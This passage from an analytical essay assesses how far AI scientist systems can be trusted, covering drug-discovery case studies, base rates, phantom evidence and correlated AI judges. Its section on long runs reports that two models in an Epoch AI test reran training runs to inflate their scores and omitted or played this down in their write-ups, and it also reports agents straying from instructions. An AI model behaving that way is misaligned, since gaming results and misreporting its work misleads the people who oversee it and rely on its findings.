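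The system could not have copied the answer from the group's paper. But people who already knew the answer wrote the question and decided what background to provide. A laboratory head asking about KX7 would not know the answer beforehand. A match on one question is also little evidence of how often the system's top-ranked hypotheses are wrong.

### When the AI also analyses the results

Robin, an AI system from the research organisation FutureHouse, proposes experiments and analyses their results, while people do the laboratory work. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. The system proposed ten disease mechanisms and chose the loss of phagocytosis, the process by which cells at the back of the eye engulf waste. It then reviewed about 400 papers and proposed 30 treatments that might restore phagocytosis.

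The team tested the five top-ranked candidates. Robin had suggested measuring how well the cells engulfed fragments of light-sensing cells, but the team used fluorescent beads because they were available. Y-27632 stood out. The team then tested ten drugs from a second round of suggestions. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan. It blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632.

Robin's analysis and a human analysis of the same experiment both found that ripasudil works, but Robin's found a 7.5-fold increase in phagocytosis and the human one found a 1.75-fold increase. Deciding which cells to count is part of the difficulty, and Ghareeb and colleagues point out that human scientists also differ on this. Robin can analyse a data set ten times and combine the answers, which reduces random variation between runs but can't correct a mistake that most of the runs share.

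*Nature* published the Robin and Co-Scientist papers on 19 May 2026. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, FutureHouse, 2026) reports that the published Robin paper includes tests in primary human cells, which come directly from human tissue. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* lists a second successful compound, KL001. According to Nature Asia, Robin's developers say the treatments still need preclinical and clinical testing.

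OpenScientist, an open-source system since described in *Nature Medicine*, worked only with existing data. In their preprint *OpenScientist*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) gave the system gene-activity data from 99 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, or its precursor conditions. The system hypothesised that the disease progresses when cells lose their ability to cope with misfolded proteins. Its hypotheses held up in a separate data set of 162 samples, and it rejected them when the researchers supplied scrambled data. The scrambled data were a useful negative control, although the system was evaluating its own hypotheses.

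Another of the OpenScientist tests shows why someone should check the analysis. Over ten runs on data about Alzheimer's disease, the researchers found that the system had treated blank cells as zeros, so it classed people with no brain scan as having a negative scan. It had also counted duplicate records as different people. The researchers fixed these problems by rewriting the instructions and cleaning the data. They could also compare the final result with a separate human analysis, which someone checking a new finding would seldom have.

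Two announcements from September 2026 describe more ambitious systems. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, describes a system that connects language models and automated reasoning to a robotic laboratory that studies brewer's yeast. The system identifies questions, recommends experiments and revises its ideas based on the results. Ross King, the study's senior author, who also worked on the breast cancer study, expects such systems to assist scientists for now, not replace them. The announcement gives no count of hypotheses or failures.

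On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that agents running its Claude models, with only high-level direction from its scientists, had discovered an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial machinery that scientists adapted for gene editing. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reported that about 950 agents searched a huge DNA database and that nobody yet knows what the enzymes do. They could be new to science and still have no medical use. By 8 October the announcement had become controversial, as Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

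### Hits and denominators

The table shows how many hypotheses each result is based on. The papers on Co-Scientist and the breast cancer drugs, and the Robin preprint, don't report that an independent laboratory repeated any of the successful experiments.

| Case | Proposed | Tested, and who chose | What counted as a hit | Hits | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs | 30 shown to experts | 5, chosen by oncologists | Fewer surviving leukaemia cells | 3 of 5 | Non-cancerous cells; no human-chosen or random drugs |
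| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs without prior evidence | Not reported | 3, chosen by experts | Fewer surviving leukaemia cells | 1 of 3 | As above |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia combinations | Not reported | 7; who chose not reported | Synergy | 5 of 7 in one cell line, 3 of 7 in the other | No human-chosen or random combinations |
| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | Not reported | 3 top-ranked targets, chosen by experts | Less scarring without toxicity | 2 of 3 | Two targets chosen by an author: 0 of 2 |
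| Co-Scientist, bacterial genes | Not reported | Top-ranked hypothesis | Match with an unpublished finding | 1 of 1 | The known answer |
| GPT-4, breast cancer, first round | 12 pairs | All 12 | Higher synergy score than both cancer treatments | 3 of 12 | Four control pairs chosen by GPT-4 |
| GPT-4, breast cancer, second round | 4 pairs | All 4 | Synergy score above zero | 3 of 4 | Three pairs from the first round |
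| Robin, first round | 30 | Top 5 in Robin's ranking | More phagocytosis | Y-27632 singled out; total not reported | Untreated cells |
| Robin, second round | Not reported | 10, chosen by the team | More phagocytosis | Ripasudil singled out; total not reported | Untreated cells and Y-27632 |
| Chalmers yeast system | Not in announcement | Not in announcement | Not in announcement | Not in announcement | Not in announcement |
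| OpenScientist, myeloma | One set of hypotheses | No laboratory test | Support in a second data set | Hypotheses supported | Scrambled data |
| Anthropic enzyme system | One system announced | Not applicable | Function unknown, so no hypothesis to score | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Researchers can test more AI proposals when each test is cheap. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude models designed 1,320 proteins to bind to given targets, and 354 of them (27%) did. But designing a molecule is a different task from choosing a target like KX7.

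### The Kosmos audit

*When AI Does Science*, a radiation biology audit of the AI scientist system Kosmos, is unusual because its two authors, Humza and Omar Nusrat, did not develop the system. They rebuilt Kosmos's analyses of three public data sets and asked whether randomly chosen genes would have done just as well.

The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair machinery respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that helps damaged cells stop dividing. The Nusrats measured five repair genes before radiation and nine p53-controlled genes six hours after. Kosmos had predicted a positive correlation, but the rank correlation across four cell lines was weakly negative (−0.40). They then drew 10,000 random sets of five genes, and 76% gave a correlation at least as strong, positive or negative. The audit classes this hypothesis as false.

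"Unsupported" might be a better word, because the data were too sparse to confirm the hypothesis or rule it out. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would turn up by chance one time in 12. Kosmos should not have presented the pattern as an interesting discovery.

The second hypothesis concerned 16 breast cancer cell lines. Kosmos proposed that the activity of two genes before radiation predicts how strongly other groups of genes react to it. For OGT, the correlation was 0.23, and 34% of random genes correlated at least as strongly. For CDO1, it was 0.70, and only 0.39% of random genes matched it. The audit counts CDO1 as a well-supported discovery.

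This verdict may be too generous, because the audit used the same data that Kosmos had searched. The 0.39% means that 39 of the 10,000 random genes matched or beat CDO1. A system that searches thousands of genes for strong correlations will find some as strong as CDO1's even if none of the genes matters. But Kosmos also drew on published research about metabolism and stress, which makes CDO1 a better candidate than a gene picked for its correlation alone. The Nusrats acknowledge that the proper test would use new data or an experiment.

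The third hypothesis was that the activity of 12 genes predicts how soon prostate cancer returns after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. In data from 248 patients, the 12-gene score correctly ranked which of two patients would relapse sooner about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It ranked patients more accurately than about 98% of 5,000 random 12-gene scores, but 37% of the random scores were linked to at least as large a difference in risk. The Nusrats call the result uncertain and suspect that the 12 genes partly reflect how fast tumour cells are dividing, as many other gene sets would.

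Of the three hypotheses audited, one was therefore supported, one uncertain and one false. If OGT and CDO1 count as separate claims, one of four was supported. One success in three is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 91%.

In a 2025 paper by the developers of the AI system Kosmos, independent scientists judged about 79% of the statements in its reports to be accurate. The rate was lowest, at about 58%, for statements that interpreted the evidence.

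The two results are compatible because a report contains many statements, only a few of which are discoveries. A report on KX7 could contain an accurate description of the data set, the right citations and a correctly calculated correlation, yet be wrong that KX7 drives the tumour. The risk of error also grows when a conclusion needs several statements to be true. If it needs three, each with an independent 79% chance of being accurate, the chance that all three are accurate is about 50%.

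### Why a hit rate is not a base rate

Three of the five leukaemia drugs tested from Co-Scientist's suggestions succeeded, but 60% is probably too high a base rate for its next idea, because the oncologists saw 30 drugs and presumably tested the five they thought most promising. The success rate for the whole list would be 10% if the other 25 drugs all failed and 93% if they all worked. The true rate is probably below 60%, but we can't tell from the experiment by how much.

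The 30 drugs were the top of a much longer ranking. A funder testing the first five ideas on a system's list should expect a higher success rate than one testing the first 500. Anyone quoting a base rate therefore has to specify how far down the list it applies.

Even when a laboratory tests everything, as in the first round of breast cancer pairs, the hit rate depends on how easy the test is to pass. In that study, 12 of the 18 non-control drugs showed some toxicity to the cancer cells on their own, mostly at high doses. If half of all approved drugs slowed the leukaemia cells, five drugs picked at random would produce three or more hits 50% of the time. If only a fifth did, the chance would be 6%, and three hits would be fairly good evidence that the drugs were well chosen. Gottweis and colleagues didn't test randomly chosen drugs, so nobody can tell which proportion is closer to the truth.

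A comparison with random drugs would still not separate the AI's skill from the oncologists'. To do so, a laboratory could test the AI's unfiltered top choices alongside drugs that oncologists picked without the AI and drugs drawn at random. The people measuring the cells would not know which drugs came from which group. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review that cites the breast cancer study, notes that comparisons between AI-generated and expert hypotheses remain limited.

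A hit rate also includes false positives, whereas a base rate counts only true hypotheses. The two are linked by:

hit rate = base rate × power + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

In the breast cancer study, 3 of 12 tests were hits, a rate of 25%. If the tests had 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, about 27% of the hypotheses tested would be true. With a 20% false-positive rate, only about 8% would be. Two negative-control pairs are too few to show which false-positive rate is closer to the truth. With only 12 tests, the underlying hit rate could also be anywhere from about 5% to 57%.

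Finally, developers choose which cases to publish. A company might try its system on 20 diseases and write up the three that went well. Roberts and colleagues guarded against selective reporting by listing every query they ran on OpenScientist during testing and explaining how they chose the featured ones. An overseer could ask any developer for such a list.

### Did the AI contribute anything new?

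Developers argue that the confirmed results show real ability. KIRA6 had no earlier preclinical evidence against this leukaemia, and Abdel-Rehim and colleagues found none of their 12 drug pairs in the cancer literature. Gottweis and colleagues add that the number of possible combinations grows so fast with the number of drugs that no laboratory could screen them all, so a good shortlist is valuable even if half of it fails.

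Ghareeb and colleagues also argue that connecting old facts is useful in itself. By 2010, scientists understood how the cancer drug dabrafenib works, but it took them another ten years to discover, through a large screen, that it protects hearing. Someone who had connected the published facts could have proposed this much sooner.

Many of the hits were close to published work, which counts against their novelty. Robin's literature search included a paper showing that Y-27632 improves phagocytosis in the same type of eye cell. Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020), in *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, had already screened for compounds that increase it. *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway* had studied ripasudil in these cells and discussed macular degeneration as background. That leaves a narrower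 new claim, that drugs of this type might treat the dry form of the disease by improving phagocytosis. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Ghareeb defends the distinction between the dry and wet forms, explaining that they have different genetic risk factors and diverge as they advance.

The liver study has a similar problem, because Guan and colleagues write that nobody had considered vorinostat, one of the successful drugs, for treating liver fibrosis, but they also cite experiments in which it reduced fibrosis in rodents. In their preprint, Gottweis and colleagues write that Co-Scientist identified "three novel epigenetic modifiers" for the disease. The journal version, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, drops "novel" from that phrase but still describes the aim as finding novel targets.

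Experts also contributed more than words like "autonomous" suggest. Gottweis and colleagues describe the KIRA6 test as a search for new candidates "without oversight", but experts chose the three drugs to test in the laboratory. Robin's data analysis relied heavily on instructions written by specialists. A laboratory without such experts might get worse results from the same system.

A finding is more likely to be true if earlier research supports it, so the success rate of such findings is a poor guide to ideas without that support. Three of the five leukaemia drugs on Co-Scientist's first list, which included drugs with existing evidence, succeeded. When the task excluded such drugs, one of three did. These numbers are far too small to prove a difference, but the second group is more relevant to KX7 if it has no earlier research behind it.

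An AI system can also go wrong by building on published findings that don't replicate. Gottweis and colleagues warn that Co-Scientist may do this because it relies on open-access papers and draws on few negative results. Robin's first success was partly a test of whether an earlier finding would replicate, because the idea of using Y-27632 came from a single published paper. The compound worked again in a different laboratory, which is evidence for the human researchers' original finding as well as for Robin's choice.

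## Does AI make false discoveries more common?

An AI scientist system can propose hypotheses far faster than people can, and more tests produce more false positives even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a system proposes 10,000 drug targets, of which 1% are true, and an automated laboratory tests them all with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. The laboratory finds 80 of the 100 true targets. It also gets a positive result for 495 of the 9,900 false ones, so only 14% of its positives are true.

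AI could also make false discoveries less common. If a system chose targets of which 30% were true, about 87% of the positive results would be true. The table compares both cases with the earlier example of 1,000 targets at a 10% base rate.

| | Targets tested | Base rate | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 1,000 | 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
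| AI adds weak candidates | 10,000 | 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| AI selects better candidates | 1,000 | 30% | 240 | 35 | 87% |

Testing the long list finds as many real targets as testing the original one, but it takes ten times as many experiments and produces eleven times as many false positives. Positive results from the long list are less reliable because a smaller share of its targets are real. If 10% of the 10,000 targets were real, the laboratory would get 450 false positives, ten times as many as from the original list, but it would also get 800 true ones, so 64% of positive results would still be true.

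A laboratory might test the AI's 10,000 targets as well as its own 1,000. It would then have 700 positives, of which 160 (23%) would be real, twice as many real targets as before. Anyone who combined the two lists and still assumed that 64% of the positives were real would waste a lot of money.

An AI system can also select good ideas after generating them. If it ranks its 10,000 targets, the laboratory can test only the top 1,000. If the ranking is no better than chance, the top 1,000 will include about 10 of the 100 true targets, and the base rate will stay at 1%. If they include 50, the base rate will rise to 5% and 46% of the positives will be true. A long list of mostly bad ideas is therefore harmless if the system is good at discarding them. Laboratories have so far tested too few AI-proposed drugs to show how good any system is at this.

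These calculations also assume that AI doesn't change the tests' 80% power or 5% false-positive rate, but there is evidence that it does.

### Phantom evidence

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, argue that generative AI lowers the likelihood ratio, here the chance that a result looks convincing if the claimed effect is real divided by the chance if it is absent. A real effect usually looks convincing in a well-powered study, so the first chance is already close to 1 and the strength of the evidence depends mostly on the second. Developers train language models to write text that people find plausible, which makes convincing results more common whether or not the claimed effects are real.

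An AI system's persuasive report about a gene is no evidence for that gene if the system would have written an equally persuasive report about whichever gene it landed on. Readers can easily miss this because they compare a result with everything it might have been. If the system picks KX7 out of some 20,000 human genes and supplies a mechanism and a page of references, the result seems too specific to be a coincidence.

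Kamitani and Shirakawa call the reader's overestimate *phantom evidence*. Let N be the number of possible results the reader has in mind, so that the reader puts the chance of a convincing fluke at 1/N. If P is the real probability of a convincing result when the effect is absent, then:

phantom evidence = log(N × P)

In the paper's running example, the reader imagines a million possible results, and a real effect has a 90% chance of looking convincing. The reader's likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by one in a million, or 900,000. But the system only ever produces about 50 distinct kinds of result (its *effective options*), so a single analysis has a 1 in 50, or 2%, chance of looking convincing when there is no effect. The true likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9/0.02, or 45.

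A likelihood ratio of 45 is still strong evidence. But suppose the system runs 20 independent analyses and reports only the best one, so the reader sees the same report as if it had run one. If the hypothesis is false, the chance that none of the analyses looks convincing is 0.98 to the 20th power, or 67%, so the chance that at least one does is 33%. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.9/0.33, or 2.7. For a hypothesis with a 10% base rate, a ratio of 45 raises the probability to 83%, while a ratio of 2.7 raises it only to 23%.

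The example leaves out *leakage*, in which information about the right answer gets into the analysis. An AI system leaks information if it picks KX7 because of a pattern in a set of patient records and then "tests" KX7 on the same records. Suppose leakage affects a tenth of analyses, and a leaked analysis looks convincing half the time when there is no effect. By Kamitani and Shirakawa's formula, the chance of a fluke from one analysis rises from 2% to 6.8%, and the chance from the best of 20 analyses rises to 76%. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so a convincing result is very weak evidence of a real effect.

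Human researchers have always been able to pick the best of 20 analyses, but doing so used to take weeks. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) warns that AI agents make this selection much easier to do and much harder to detect from the final report. At ten analyses a day, the system in the running example would more likely than not produce a convincing fluke within four days. Correction is much slower, since each replication in the cancer project took nearly four years.

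Kamitani and Shirakawa point out that once the data are recorded, no later processing can add information about whether the effect exists. This applies to better prose, sharper figures, and a favourable grade from a second AI model that is given only the report.

Neuroscientists, for example, use AI to reconstruct the image a person is looking at from their brain activity, and the results can be photorealistic. But an image generator makes realistic pictures even if the brain data contribute almost nothing. As an illustration, suppose 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic. Realism then has a likelihood ratio of 1.06, so it is barely evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. A harder test is whether the reconstruction identifies the right image out of 100. If genuine reconstructions pass 90% of the time and spurious ones 1% of the time, passing is much stronger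 evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 90.

### How far this applies to biology

The drop in the likelihood ratio from 45 to 2.7 depends on numbers that Kamitani and Shirakawa chose for illustration, and some of the assumptions behind it are doubtful. Twenty analyses of one data set are rarely independent, since they share the same patients and often most of the same code. If the 20 were equivalent to only five independent ones, the chance of a fluke would be about 10% instead of 33%, and the likelihood ratio would be 9.4 instead of 2.7. Kamitani and Shirakawa accept that there is no unique way to count the analyses someone might have tried.

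They also keep the numerator at 90% after 20 analyses, although running more analyses also makes a real effect more likely to look convincing at least once. Allowing for that raises the ratio only from 2.7 to 3.0.

The million imagined results are harder to defend. A biologist who reads that KX7 is linked to survival at p = 0.05 presumably thinks there is roughly a 1-in-20 chance of a fluke, and competent analysts measure chance by scrambling the data and rerunning the analysis. Kamitani and Shirakawa reply that scrambling the data only at the last step doesn't account for any earlier selection. This seems right, and it means most of the danger for biologists comes from selection. At the usual 5% threshold, 20 independent analyses have a 64% chance of producing at least one positive result even when there is no real effect.

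The argument is weakest where a fake can't easily pass the test, and Kamitani and Shirakawa list physical experiments with criteria fixed in advance among those cases. Phantom evidence is therefore mainly a problem for untested hypotheses and analyses of existing data, though a robotic laboratory that ran 20 versions of an experiment and reported only one would have the same problem.

An experiment offers this protection only if its data are real. Thomas Burger, a computational biologist, distinguishes AI output that scientists will test from AI-generated data that they use as evidence, for example to fill in missing measurements or create a comparison group. *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026) explains that a mistake in the first case wastes an experiment or loses a good candidate. In the second, the invented data become part of the evidence.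 Burger worries most about subtle changes to real data during a long computational workflow, which would be hard to notice. Such changes could also hide a real effect.

### What agents report when there is nothing to find

The denominator of the likelihood ratio can be measured. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave AI agents simulated financial data sets, each covering 700 months, and asked whether any of eight variables could help forecast an asset's returns. Liu designed 110 of the data sets so that nothing predicted the returns.

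Claude Opus 5.5 nevertheless reported a successful forecasting model in 34% of the empty data sets, GPT-6.1 Sol in 16%, GPT-6.1 Terra in 44% and the smaller open-weight model Qwen3-32B in 35%. A standard statistical test, corrected for the number of variables, gave a false positive in 8%. When Liu included a weak but real predictor, Opus detected it 74% of the time and the standard test 56%. Opus was therefore only about twice as likely to report a success when there was a real predictor as when there was none (a likelihood ratio of 2), compared with 7 times as likely for the standard test.

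The agents were not necessarily worse at analysis. Liu relaxed the standard test until it made as many false positives as each agent, and then found no clear difference in detection between the test and any of the three commercial agents. Nobody had told the agents what standard to use, and they seem to have accepted weaker evidence, which is easier to fix than an inability to tell signal from noise. Liu used simple, artificial financial data, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to biology.

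Agents can also look right without evidence by using prior knowledge or eliminating the other options in a question. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents 18 questions about data from single cells, such as which gene identifies a certain type of cell. Agents running Claude models answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% without it.

Zhang and Li then edited the data, either removing the evidence for the right answer or reversing it so that it favoured a different one. They gave credit only if the agent was right on the original data, changed or qualified its answer when the evidence disappeared, and switched answers when the evidence reversed. The agents scored 41% by this standard. In one run with the gene PECAM1 deleted from the data, the agent noted that PECAM1 was missing but still gave it as the answer, and the benchmark marked it correct.

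PECAM1 was the right answer, so no harm came of it, but KX7 might be the wrong one. If a model's training text includes papers claiming that KX7 drives tumours, the model may report that a set of patient records supports this, whatever the records show. An overseer who took the report as new evidence would be counting the old papers twice.

### The null result gap

Chauhan (2026) argues in *Dead Science Walking* that AI scientist systems learn from a literature that underreports failed experiments, because researchers tend to publish the ones that worked. Chauhan defines the *null result gap* as the share of published hypotheses that papers present as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. In psychology, if papers report success for 92% of hypotheses and only 36% replicate, the gap is 56 percentage points. Chauhan roughly estimates the gap at 60 points in drug discovery and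 35 in cancer biology.

An AI system can widen the gap at three stages. When it searches for papers about KX7, it is more likely to find positive ones, because authors often leave negative findings out of titles and abstracts. When it summarises them, it may present mixed evidence as more conclusive than it is. Chauhan cites a study in which language models overgeneralised scientific findings in 26–73% of summaries and were nearly five times as likely to do so as people. When an AI reviewer chooses which hypotheses to pursue, it may favour those stated fluently and confidently.

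Chauhan gives the stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which together amplify the distortion about 2.2 times. These values are assumptions based on evidence from other settings, and Chauhan says nobody has measured them in a working AI scientist system. More cautious values of 1.1 at every stage still give 1.33, but this is weak support for amplification because the definition doesn't allow a multiplier below 1. The formula therefore can't represent a system that would reduce the distortion by deliberately searching for failed replications.

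The drug discovery estimate also relies partly on a mistake. Chauhan writes that Amgen confirmed 11 of 53 landmark papers, but it confirmed 6, or 11%. The correct figure would, if anything, widen the gap. But Amgen chose its papers for novelty, so neither figure applies to drug discovery as a whole.

The evidence for the individual steps is better than the evidence for the 2.2 figure. In one study that Chauhan cites, researchers asked ChatGPT-4o-mini to assess 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other concerns. It wrote 6,510 reports and didn't mention the problems in any of them. The model is now old, and a system with access to a retraction database could do better. But no database can include failures that nobody reported, and companies often drop drugs without explaining why.

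Liu's experiments show how a one-sided literature might affect an analysis. In a separate set of simulated data, Liu added one sentence to the instructions, saying either that earlier research indicated a real signal or that success was very unlikely. Opus reported success in 61% of the data sets with the encouraging sentence and 32% with the discouraging one, and Terra did so in 87% and 34%. The encouraging sentence also increased false positives in data sets with no signal. It is reasonable for an agent to consider earlier research, but if most of the failures are missing from it, the agent will start out too optimistic about KX7 and judge its own results too leniently. Models may be lenient in conversation too, as the title of *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) suggests.

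Chauhan also expects the problem to compound. One AI system could publish a claim about KX7, a second could cite it, and a third could count both as independent support, even though no laboratory had tested the claim. Chauhan calls this "replication laundering" and concedes there is no direct evidence of it yet.

### Models that make the same mistakes

An overseer might hope to catch errors by asking several AI models about KX7 and trusting the finding if they agree. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested AI judges on pairs of answers for which the better one was already known. Ten judges built on five small open-weight models had an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. The number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information is:

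effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

With n = 10 and a correlation of 0.21, this gives the equivalent of about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges soon stops helping, because at that correlation even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

More capable models made more similar mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies and were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

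Correlated errors make a second judge's agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose two judges are each wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, the second judge's agreement would multiply the odds that the first was right by 11.5 (0.92/0.08). If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second judge repeats the first one's mistakes about 60% of the time, and its agreement multiplies the odds by only about 1.6. Such a second opinion is hardly worth having, and it could do harm if a laboratory skipped a real replication because of it.

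Other comparisons also found strongly correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues, however, found that sharing a developer made little difference, with a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. So choosing models from different companies may not make their errors much more independent.

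When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number of independent judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But extra independence doesn't help much if it comes from judges that are often wrong. The mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than that of the three leading models from different companies, at 93.3%.

None of these studies tested models on whether a biological finding was true. The correlations on such questions could be lower, or higher if every model was trained on the same papers about KX7.

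### Long runs and flattering write-ups

Mistakes can also build up within a single system. As agents take over more steps of drug research, a small error can affect which tools they use next, what evidence they collect and what they decide (Mukherjee, 2026, *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*). If an analysis takes 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, and nothing corrects the mistakes, the whole analysis has only a 37% chance of being free of errors. This calculation is pessimistic because many errors are harmless or easy to notice, but it shows why a system can do well on short tasks and still be unreliable on tasks that take a week.

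Whether agents recover from their mistakes is therefore important. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes two trials in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the questions behind unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they were bad at abandoning approaches that weren't working, and they strayed from their instructions. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the papers the agents produced.

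A reader can discount a weak result if the write-up is honest about it, but the write-ups were not honest in a test that the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way of training language models. The benchmark was a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for speed, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

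Both models reported more than that. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and kept the ones that scored highest. Their working notes show that both recognised this would inflate the scores. Fable 5's notes describe the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also described their methods as more original than they were.

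This is the best-of-20 problem from the running example, but in a real system and with a write-up that left out the number of attempts. The evidence comes from only one machine-learning task, and Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion, though the cause hardly matters to an overseer. The researchers found the reruns because they had the full record of what the models did. A journal editor with only the write-up would have had no reason to suspect anything.

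*FIRE-Bench* (2026) suggests that few of these unsupported claims are discoveries that the graders failed to recognise. In its tests, agents tried to rediscover published findings. Between 76% and 95% of their false-positive claims, depending on the agent, either contradicted the published conclusion or were unrelated to it. Only about 5–11% were plausible alternatives. This assumes that the published conclusions were right, which would be a riskier assumption in preclinical biology.

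### How AI could make false discoveries rarer

AI could also make false discoveries less common, because an agent that can easily run 20 analyses and report only the best one can also report all 20. If KX7 is linked to survival in 18 of 20 reasonable analyses, the link at least doesn't depend on one lucky choice of analysis.

Choosing better candidates to test would help most, and reading more widely is a plausible way to do that. In the liver fibrosis study, Co-Scientist's choices did better than Gary Peltz's own, which were drugs prominent in the fibrosis literature (Google DeepMind, 2026). People tend to think of well-known candidates first, whereas a model can search thousands of papers for ones that few specialists have considered. But the comparison was very small, and Google DeepMind is describing its own product. Reading more papers also doesn't correct for the failed experiments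 missing from the literature. Chauhan proposes a database of these experiments, with the method, result and effect size of each, that AI systems could search to avoid proposing ideas that have already been ruled out.

There is better evidence for easy-to-run robustness tests, which check whether a result survives reasonable attempts to break it. Fa and Culjak argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) that scientists should use agents mainly to search for ways a claim could fail. The random-gene comparisons that exposed a weak Kosmos hypothesis in *When AI Does Science* were tests of this kind.

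Liu tested an even simpler measure, using one added sentence to tell the agents to report success only if they would reject "no predictability" at the 5% level after accounting for everything they had tried. The table gives the results with and without this rule. Liu reran Sol and Terra for the comparison, so their figures without the rule differ slightly from those above.

| | False positives, no rule | False positives, with rule | Real effects detected, no rule | Real effects detected, with rule |
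|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

The rule looks worth using for Opus. If Opus's rates held for the 10,000 targets, of which 1% are true, it would report about 3,400 positives without the rule, 74 of them true, and about 340 with it, 45 of them true. The share of positives that were true would rise from 2% to 13%. Sol would report almost no false targets, but would find only 6 of the 100 true ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much it matters to miss a true target, and a children's cancer charity might well prefer the longer list. Liu also cautions that Opus's actual false-positive rate under the rule could still be above 5%.

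Hiding information is another easy measure. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with anonymous labels in ten of their tasks, agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. With the names hidden, the agents apparently relied more on the data. An overseer could use this as a form of blinding, by having an agent analyse the patient records without knowing which gene the label KX7 stood for. But the agent then couldn't use knowledge about the gene that would help it notice a mistake in the data.

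Rerunning published analyses on the original data should be one of the easier jobs to give AI agents, because it needs only a computer. Agents could expose coding errors and unreported choices in far more papers than people have time to check. Zhang and Li list research replication among the tasks that developers now use to test agents, but success on such a test doesn't show that fewer false findings go undetected. Agents also need the original data, and the cancer replication project seldom found it publicly available.

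## Can experts or AI reviewers tell which findings will hold?

Replication is so slow that overseers will have to judge most AI-generated findings without it. They could ask specialists whether the KX7 result looks sound, or ask an AI model to review the evidence. Researchers have tested both approaches by asking specialists and AI models to predict experimental results they could not yet have known.

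### Cancer researchers' forecasts

*Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman, 2017) reports forecasts by 138 experts and 58 trainees for the first six mouse studies in the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology. On average, the experts gave the replications a 75% chance of reaching statistical significance and a 50% chance of matching the original effect size. Five of the six replications had results when the paper came out, and none of those met either criterion.

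If each replication had a 75% chance of success, all five would fail only about once in 1,000 times. By the end of the project, 12% of positive effects from animal experiments had reached statistical significance again. At that rate, five failures in a row would happen about half the time.

The usual measure of such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. The experts averaged 0.55 when forecasting significance, and only 4% of them scored below 0.25.

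Knowing the topic didn't seem to help. Experts averaged 0.61 on studies close to their own work and 0.52 on the others, though that difference could be due to chance. More confident forecasters did worse. Researchers with more highly cited work did better, because they were more pessimistic.

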